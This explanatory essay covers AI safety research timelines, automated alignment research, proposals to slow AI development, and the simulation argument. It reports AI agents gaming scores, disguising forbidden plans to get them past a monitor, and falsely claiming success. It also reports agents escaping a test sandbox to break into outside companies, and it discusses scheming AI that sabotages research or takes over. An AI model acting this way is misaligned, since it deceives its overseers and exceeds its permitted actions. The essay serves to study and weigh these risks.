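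OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the worldwide rate given earlier, a fifth of the 2023 total would equal about 6 per cent of capacity after one year and 0.6 per cent after three.

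The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and that OpenAI then moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the fifth. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

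When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that it needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing models in development more than theories about how to make future models safe.

The plan is hard to judge by this attempt, because the team had neither the time nor the chips that OpenAI had promised. The attempt is better evidence of a practical weakness, which is that safety researchers who need a company's chips have to compete for them with its products. OpenAI's public promise did not protect the team from losing that competition.

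### How much faster safety research must become

Suppose that at the present pace safety theory is four years away and general AI is two years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, general AI arrives after 2.4 months and safety theory after 4.8, so safety theory still comes too late.

| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | General AI arrives after | Safety theory arrives after |
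|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 24 months | 48 months |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 10-fold | 20-fold | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 10-fold | 30-fold | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
| none | 3-fold | 24 months | 16 months |

In general, if safety needs S years and general AI needs T, and AI speeds them up by factors of s and c respectively, safety comes first only if s/c is greater than S/T. In this example S/T is 2, so AI has to speed up safety work more than twice as much as capability work. An equal speed-up would still shorten the gap from two years to about ten weeks, so a much smaller delay to general AI would close it.

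Delaying the speed-up of safety research means it has to be larger. If capability research speeds up tenfold today and safety research speeds up only five weeks later, the remaining 3.9 years of safety work have to fit into about five weeks. That takes a 39-fold speed-up, compared with 20-fold if safety research also speeds up today.

Steps that people have to do at their own pace also delay safety work. If a tenth of the safety work consists of people checking results, the checking alone takes 4.8 months. General AI arrives after 2.4 months in this example, so the safety work would finish too late even if AI did all the rest instantly. Long training runs and other slow steps in capability research would delay general AI, leaving more time for safety work.

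It also matters whether AI systems add more researchers or faster ones. Yudkowsky argued that safety research is harder to divide among many workers than general AI research. With the illustrative values of λ used earlier, 0.8 for general AI and 0.3 for safety, a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up general AI research 40-fold and safety research only 4-fold, so adding more copies could leave safety further behind than before. Researchers who think faster would avoid this problem, because speed helps with work that has to happen in sequence.

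### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI systems have already done some alignment research. One of the Superalignment team's few publications, from December 2023, studied how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, just as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2026, Anthropic gave such a problem to agents running on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), the agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap, far more than human researchers did. They also found ways to cheat the scoring.

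In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader test in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small, publicly downloadable language models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
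| Jailbreaks | obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safety training |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | states, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that a given source does not support |
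| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently instead of signalling what it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents wrote a literature survey. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitoring program, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code before it ran. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result.

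The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of Claude or any other larger model into the small one and from training on the test questions, both of which would have been easy ways to succeed.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If training raised a model's score from 40 to 70 per cent, the method had closed half of the 60-point gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

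The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. This suggests that the variety of tests, which people had chosen, was important.

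### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they submitted 30 ideas, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored in the same way.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it, and each cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

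Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the agents could test and improve their ideas and the human researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of about 3 percentage points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The test that the agents never saw is a useful check on this exaggeration, because they could not use its scores to pick a winner.

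The result also depends heavily on whether the agents are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one, so an experienced researcher with a good idea came fairly close without running any experiments.

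Chen and colleagues also started each of 30 new runs from one human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Current agents may therefore not need human guidance to find good methods, once someone has supplied the tests that define success.

In the experiment most relevant to the wider plan, a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, had closed 72 per cent. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The result also covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

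Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The monitor could find these attempts partly because the agents described what they were doing in their reasoning, which future models might not do.

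The first version of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. This fits the evidence better, because there are no tests for failures that nobody has noticed.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running the model and additional money for chips.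 The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering without help, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Their research judgement was much worse:

- They gave up promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5.
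- They treated a few failed attempts as proof that nothing would work.
- When reviews by other AI systems criticised the design of the research, they added caveats to their claims instead of changing the design.
- They finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection.

A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

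Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability cannot explain the difference between the two results. The agents did well when a program could score every attempt within the hour, but badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Both questions of the second kind called for ordinary experiments rather than unusually philosophical work, so there is probably a lot of empirical safety research that these agents could not yet do alone.

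### Why safety research is hard to check

Even agents that could write publishable papers might not make AI safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to mislead them.

The argument concerns the final judgement that an AI is safe enough to use. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, because they can't give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They then have to judge how far this evidence applies, and experts may disagree about such judgements or all make the same mistake. An AI trained on people's flawed judgements will learn to produce work that they approve of, and its remaining errors will tend to be ones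 they don't notice.

Reviewers who combine many results could also make a serious mistake by treating them as independent. Suppose they start with even odds that an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the AI is unsafe falls to 0.1 per cent. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to only one piece of evidence, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance is 33 per cent. Copies of one model share their training, so their papers are likely to share assumptions.

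Human researchers make errors, but science usually corrects them when later experiments fail. Capability researchers get this correction quickly, since a bad idea produces a model with worse scores. In safety research, the correction might come only after someone has released a misaligned AI. AI could also produce more work than people have time to review, or arguments they cannot follow.

Some of these problems are already visible. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent. A person can easily catch this by running the code, but a false claim that a result from a small model also holds for a superintelligent one is much harder to detect.

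An AI researcher that is itself misaligned would be worse. It could sabotage its work or deliberately underperform. In an online discussion, Carlsmith restates one critic's argument that developers will train AI to seek human approval over long periods, and that this will produce good-looking work until the AI takes over to get more reward. On this view, training can discourage many kinds of bad work but cannot punish a successful takeover, because nobody would be able to punish the AI afterwards.

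### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith agrees that checking is the central difficulty, but he thinks some types of research are harder to check than others. Improvements in a number, which are common in capability research, are the easiest to check. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of judging experiments and mathematical proofs. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can judge it only by thinking about it, and their record in fields such as philosophy is much weaker.

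He therefore proposes to automate empirical safety research first and use it to make conceptual work easier to check. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how AI systems behave when people can't check their work, on what happens inside the networks, and on how well one AI can help people find errors in another's output. People could still make the final decision, review the work as it came in, and step in when they found a problem.

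Carlsmith's plan is a good answer to the claim that people need a finished theory before AI can help at all, but the experiments of 2026 support only the first part of the plan. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can improve a numerical score. The plan also needs agents that can do ordinary science before it can move on to conceptual work, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at ordinary science.

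Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing ways of checking AI work would be enough. One method is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it performs as well on tasks they can't, but nobody can directly confirm that it does. Another is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller judgements may still be too hard for people, and current methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems where experts know the answer and the reviewers do not, which would at least measure how often the methods fail.

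Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with an AI that might be secretly working against its developers. Such behaviour might not arise in the AI systems they want to use. If it does, developers might detect and prevent it. If they can't, they could try to get safe, high-quality research from an AI they don't trust, which Carlsmith finds "quite scary". This last option would require very good methods of checking the work itself, since the AI might be looking for any error that people would miss.

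He is also somewhat reassured that capability researchers have to evaluate difficult work too. The same problems could slow them down, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve those problems. However, the solutions might come too late in an intelligence explosion to leave enough time for safety research, and mistakes may matter more there than in capability research.

Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. More serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each test would take far longer. If they are right, automation would make the ratio s/c less than 1, and the gap between safety and general AI would widen in proportion to the time left.

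Even a trustworthy automated researcher could fail because its owners gave it too few chips or too little time. Carlsmith considers this an extremely serious risk and says he has no clever solution. People would have to provide the resources and hold back capability research until the safety work is finished.

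## Slowing AI development to gain time for safety

Safety researchers would have more time if companies slowed work on more capable AI, either by choice or because governments limited the computing power they could use. How much a delay would help depends on how close general AI is when the delay begins and whether safety research continues during it.

### When a delay is worth most

In the race model described earlier, safety theory has about a 34 per cent chance of coming first if the median waits are 20 years for general AI and 30 for safety. The chance is the same if the waits are 3 and 4.5 years, because their ratio is the same. A fixed delay changes that ratio far more when the waits are short. If general AI is delayed by two years, a 20-year wait becomes 22 years, still much less than 30, but a 3-year wait becomes 5 years, which is more than 4.5.

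| Median wait for AI / safety | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 years | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| 10 / 15 years | 34% | 38% | 41% |
| 3 / 4.5 years | 34% | 45% | 54% |

The table treats the two dates as independent. If their correlation were 0.8 instead, a two-year delay would raise the chance of solving safety in time from 20 to 26 per cent in the first row and from 20 to 59 per cent in the last.

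The table also assumes that safety research continues at full pace. If researchers did only half their usual work during a two-year delay, they would gain one year of research instead of two, and the chance in the last row would rise to 45 per cent instead of 54. This could easily happen, because many of them test their methods on large models, and a ban on training these would leave them with less to study. A delay could also help more than the table suggests if companies moved staff and chips from capability research to safety.

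Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different reason for slowing development later rather than sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

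Waiting to delay AI development until it is close to becoming dangerous requires knowing when that point is near. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict when AI will gain dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would be much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development early, possibly for decades.

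### An agreement to cap training runs

Under one draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation anyone may use to train an AI. The agreement aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research, so it would prevent an intelligence explosion for as long as it held.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
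| above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |

These limits are far below what AI companies use today. By the rough estimate given earlier, OpenAI used 600 to 1,000 times the maximum computation to train GPT-6 Astra, and the same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Under the limits, people could still use existing models, and companies could still develop AI for specific purposes such as self-driving cars.

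Verification would start with the chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and few companies can make them. Coalition members would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to check what the chips were doing.

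The 16-chip limit would make a secret run above the cap very slow. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take roughly five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But they could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so a group with too few chips to attract inspectors could run small experiments that require approval without getting it.

The United States and China would each have a veto over the coalition's decisions. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could take stronger action to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods worked. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that governments could misuse its monitoring powers,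 but they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, since an aligned superintelligence might put enormous power in the hands of one to ten people.

### How quickly software would erode the cap

A fixed cap on FLOP restricts capability less each year as software improves. If software became 100 times as efficient, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes 10^26 today. If efficiency grew g-fold a year, the 100-fold gain would take ln 100 / ln g years. A 1,000-fold gain would let the same legal run roughly match GPT-6 Astra's run.

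| Improvement per year | Years to a 100-fold gain | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 17 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. The rates of 1.5 and 10 are the lowest and highest estimates discussed earlier, while 6 and 60 illustrate faster research. Reaching the 60-fold rate would require progress about 3.7 times as fast as the threefold trend, which AI researchers might achieve.

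The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. If it fell by a factor of three each year to keep pace with software, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Software can also improve in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

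For these reasons they would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The coalition would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and would check that monitored training runs used no unapproved methods. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

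A cap might last longer than the table suggests, because software research also uses computation. The rate of software progress might fall towards the 1.5-fold estimate for small models, unless researchers made up for the loss of large experiments by finding improvements that work on small models. Anyone who believes compute bottlenecks would prevent a software explosion should also expect a cap to last longer.

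A milder rule would freeze training runs at their present size. If effective compute grows about 8-fold a year and a freeze leaves only the threefold growth from software, reaching any given level takes 1.9 times as long. In the race model, that raises the chance that safety is solved first from 34 to 59 per cent, assuming that the date general AI arrives depends only on effective compute. A freeze multiplies the wait instead of adding to it, as a two-year delay would, so its effect is the same whether general AI is 3 years away or 20.

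### What AI companies tried in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman paused some of OpenAI's training and said society might need time to adapt to new levels of capability. The dilemma in the title is that each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though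 all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown but wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed this aim in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

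In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

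In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders check what the company does but does not slow it down. Competitors would also need an exemption from US antitrust law to agree on limits to the pace of progress.

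Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei within hours, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Two days later Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a training run will be safe, before runs that it expects to improve a model considerably.

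Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Governments did take smaller steps. Later in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, and Trump and six technology companies signed a nonbinding accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

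### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. If they stay in those roles, safety research could speed up during the delay.

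Six weeks is still very short. If every company had waited that long when general AI was three years away, safety's chance of winning in the race model would have risen by 1.4 percentage points. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year that included six weeks without any progress would still bring nearly 1.8 times the progress of a year at the old pace.

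Amodei also proposed a law that would require companies to:

- assess risks before they train, use or release a new frontier model;
- accept tests and audits by the government or licensed outsiders;
- give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees;
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one;
- meet safety standards that rise with a model's capability.

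The waiting period is a legal version of the minimum generation time discussed earlier. A 90-day wait would stretch a four-month round of improvement to less than seven months, because people and older models could keep working on the successor in the meantime. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which would lengthen a four-month round by at most 12 per cent. A required wait would have much more effect if rounds became very short, because even a 60-day wait would limit a company to about six rounds a year.

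Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day. They want AI companies to agree on a limit to how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

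Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Under Amodei's proposal, the law would settle such questions.

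Critics doubted that Anthropic had given up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors, before its stock market launch. Outsiders could not confirm the original date or the new one, and Anthropic released two new models in November. The company itself also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Evaluators inside the company could answer part of this objection if they can publish their findings.

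In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of trying to stay near the front in the hope that competitors will copy its good practices. He argues that this also encourages competitors to race, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence.

The US Congress, which Democrats were due to control from January 2027, largely determines whether any of the proposed rules become law, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

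### Whether rivals would catch up

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. A pause by one country can delay general AI only until its rivals catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the race model with waits of 3 and 4.5 years, a six-month delay raises the chance that safety is solved first from 34 to 40 per cent. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

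ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that these worries leave out how much Chinese companies depend on American progress. It estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already tested, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

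Computing power also makes the American lead more durable. When effective compute grows 8-fold a year, a company that gives up half its chips falls only four months behind where it would have been. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computation or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Withholding finished models from release would preserve the lead better, but it would not slow the growth of capability inside the companies.

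Some business commentators suspect the companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, observes that new models cost billions of dollars to train and that most business customers don't use the best existing ones. Rules on AI could also hurt cheaper competitors. Another executive, Minyang Jiang, argues that companies that slow down would fall behind those that don't. Both effects are possible, but if Mikhailov is right that a slowdown would save money, companies have less to lose from an agreement than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

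### The cost to people alive now

Every year of delay also postpones any benefits of advanced AI. Most businesses may lose little by waiting. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research finding that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours in August 2025, so companies could gain a lot by making better use of the models they have. This argument does not apply to people dying of diseases that only a more capable AI might cure.

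In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for speed, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. His models include how quickly safety improves, how much people prefer benefits that come sooner, and how much better life might become. In these models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly at first and slowing down near the end.

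A simplified calculation illustrates this, using illustrative numbers that are not Bostrom's. Suppose superintelligence either kills everyone or lets everyone then alive live vastly longer. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, so in a one-year delay that share would lose their chance of a much longer life. If the probability that superintelligence kills everyone is p, the delay benefits people alive now only if it reduces p by more than about 0.75 × (1 − p) percentage points.

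Suppose that AI built before safety theory is finished kills everyone in one case out of five, and that AI built afterwards never does. In the race model, the risk without a delay is about 13 per cent, so a year's delay has to reduce it by more than 0.65 percentage points to be worthwhile. If general AI is 3 years away and safety theory 4.5, the delay reduces the risk by 2.2 points and is clearly worthwhile. If they are 20 and 30 years away, it reduces the risk by less than 0.4 points and is not worthwhile. If AI built before the theory is finished always caused extinction, as MIRI fears, the delay would be worthwhile in both cases.

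The answer also changes if other things matter besides the length and quality of existing people's lives. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and accepted that concern for children favours waiting longer, but said that concern for elderly parents favours waiting less. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances.

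Counting future generations makes the largest difference to how long a delay can be justified. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas a delay of a few years would harm them very little, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a long wait. Bostrom writes in the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse the timing from this point of view as well, but left it for future work, which he might never do.

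## Whether a close finish would be evidence that we live in a simulation

If researchers finished safety theory within months of somebody building general AI, most people would attribute the timing to chance. A stranger explanation is that we live in a computer simulation run by someone interested in close races. That would be plausible only if simulated people were common and simulators chose this moment in history unusually often.

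### Bostrom's three possibilities

An ancestor simulation is a detailed computer simulation of a historical period, including conscious people. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of the following is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach technological maturity, which he calls the "posthuman" stage.
2. Almost no mature civilisations run many ancestor simulations.
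3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, for example at the level of single synapses. The share of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

P is the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, I is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If P is 10 per cent and I is 1 per cent, one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations.

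| Simulations per interested civilisation (N) | Share of people who live in simulations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Bostrom uses a weak principle of indifference to get from this share to a belief about ourselves. If a fifth of the population carries a stretch of DNA with no visible effects, someone who hasn't been tested should put their chance of carrying it at a fifth. Similarly, if 99.9 per cent of people live in simulations and nothing in your experience indicates which group you belong to, you should be 99.9 per cent confident that you live in one.

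The argument does not show which of the three propositions is true. Bostrom thought it sensible to divide belief roughly evenly among them, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we live in a simulation.

### What a simulation costs to run

Bostrom estimates how many operations it would take to simulate all of human history by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for each brain. He gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36. The product is 1.5×10^34 to 1.5×10^37, or 15 times as much, but this hardly affects his conclusion. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. Such a machine would finish even 1.5×10^37 operations in 15 millionths of a second.

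Simulating people's surroundings would add less computation than one might expect. The simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody used a microscope. Computers are an exception, because people can check their results, so the simulators might have to reproduce them down to single logic elements. The 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra perform about 5×10^20 FLOP a second, while eight billion brains at 10^15 each perform 8×10^24. Even if each FLOP took a thousand operations to reproduce, simulating the brains would still take 16 times as much computation as simulating those chips. After an intelligence explosion, the machines would probably take far more than the brains. Bostrom suggests that if this made a mature civilisation too demanding to simulate, we should expect our simulation to end just before we become one.

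Nobody knows how to build a computer from a planet. Running times would be much longer with the figures given earlier for conventional chips. The table assumes 10^15 FLOP a second for each brain.

| Computer | FLOP a second | Time to simulate all of human history |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre, today's chips | 10^22 | 475,000 years |
| The same, with chips 200 times as efficient | 2×10^24 | 2,400 years |
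| The same, near the Landauer limit | 3×10^28 | 58 days |
| Planet-sized computer | 10^42 | less than a millionth of a second |

Tight limits on computation would therefore make simulations rarer. If civilisations never got past the second row, each might run a handful of ancestor simulations instead of millions, and f could fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A critic who believes such limits will prevent an intelligence explosion has less reason to suspect our world is simulated. *Dreams of AIXI*, a LessWrong post that predicts many levels of simulations within simulations, also treats the ultimate physical limits of computation as the main unknown.

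This argument has two weaknesses. First, a limit on what each chip can do does not limit how many chips a patient civilisation builds. A million one-gigawatt data centres with today's chips could simulate human history in about six months, though they would need many times the power that the world now uses. Second, if our world is a simulation, the limits that physicists measure here may not apply to the computer running it.

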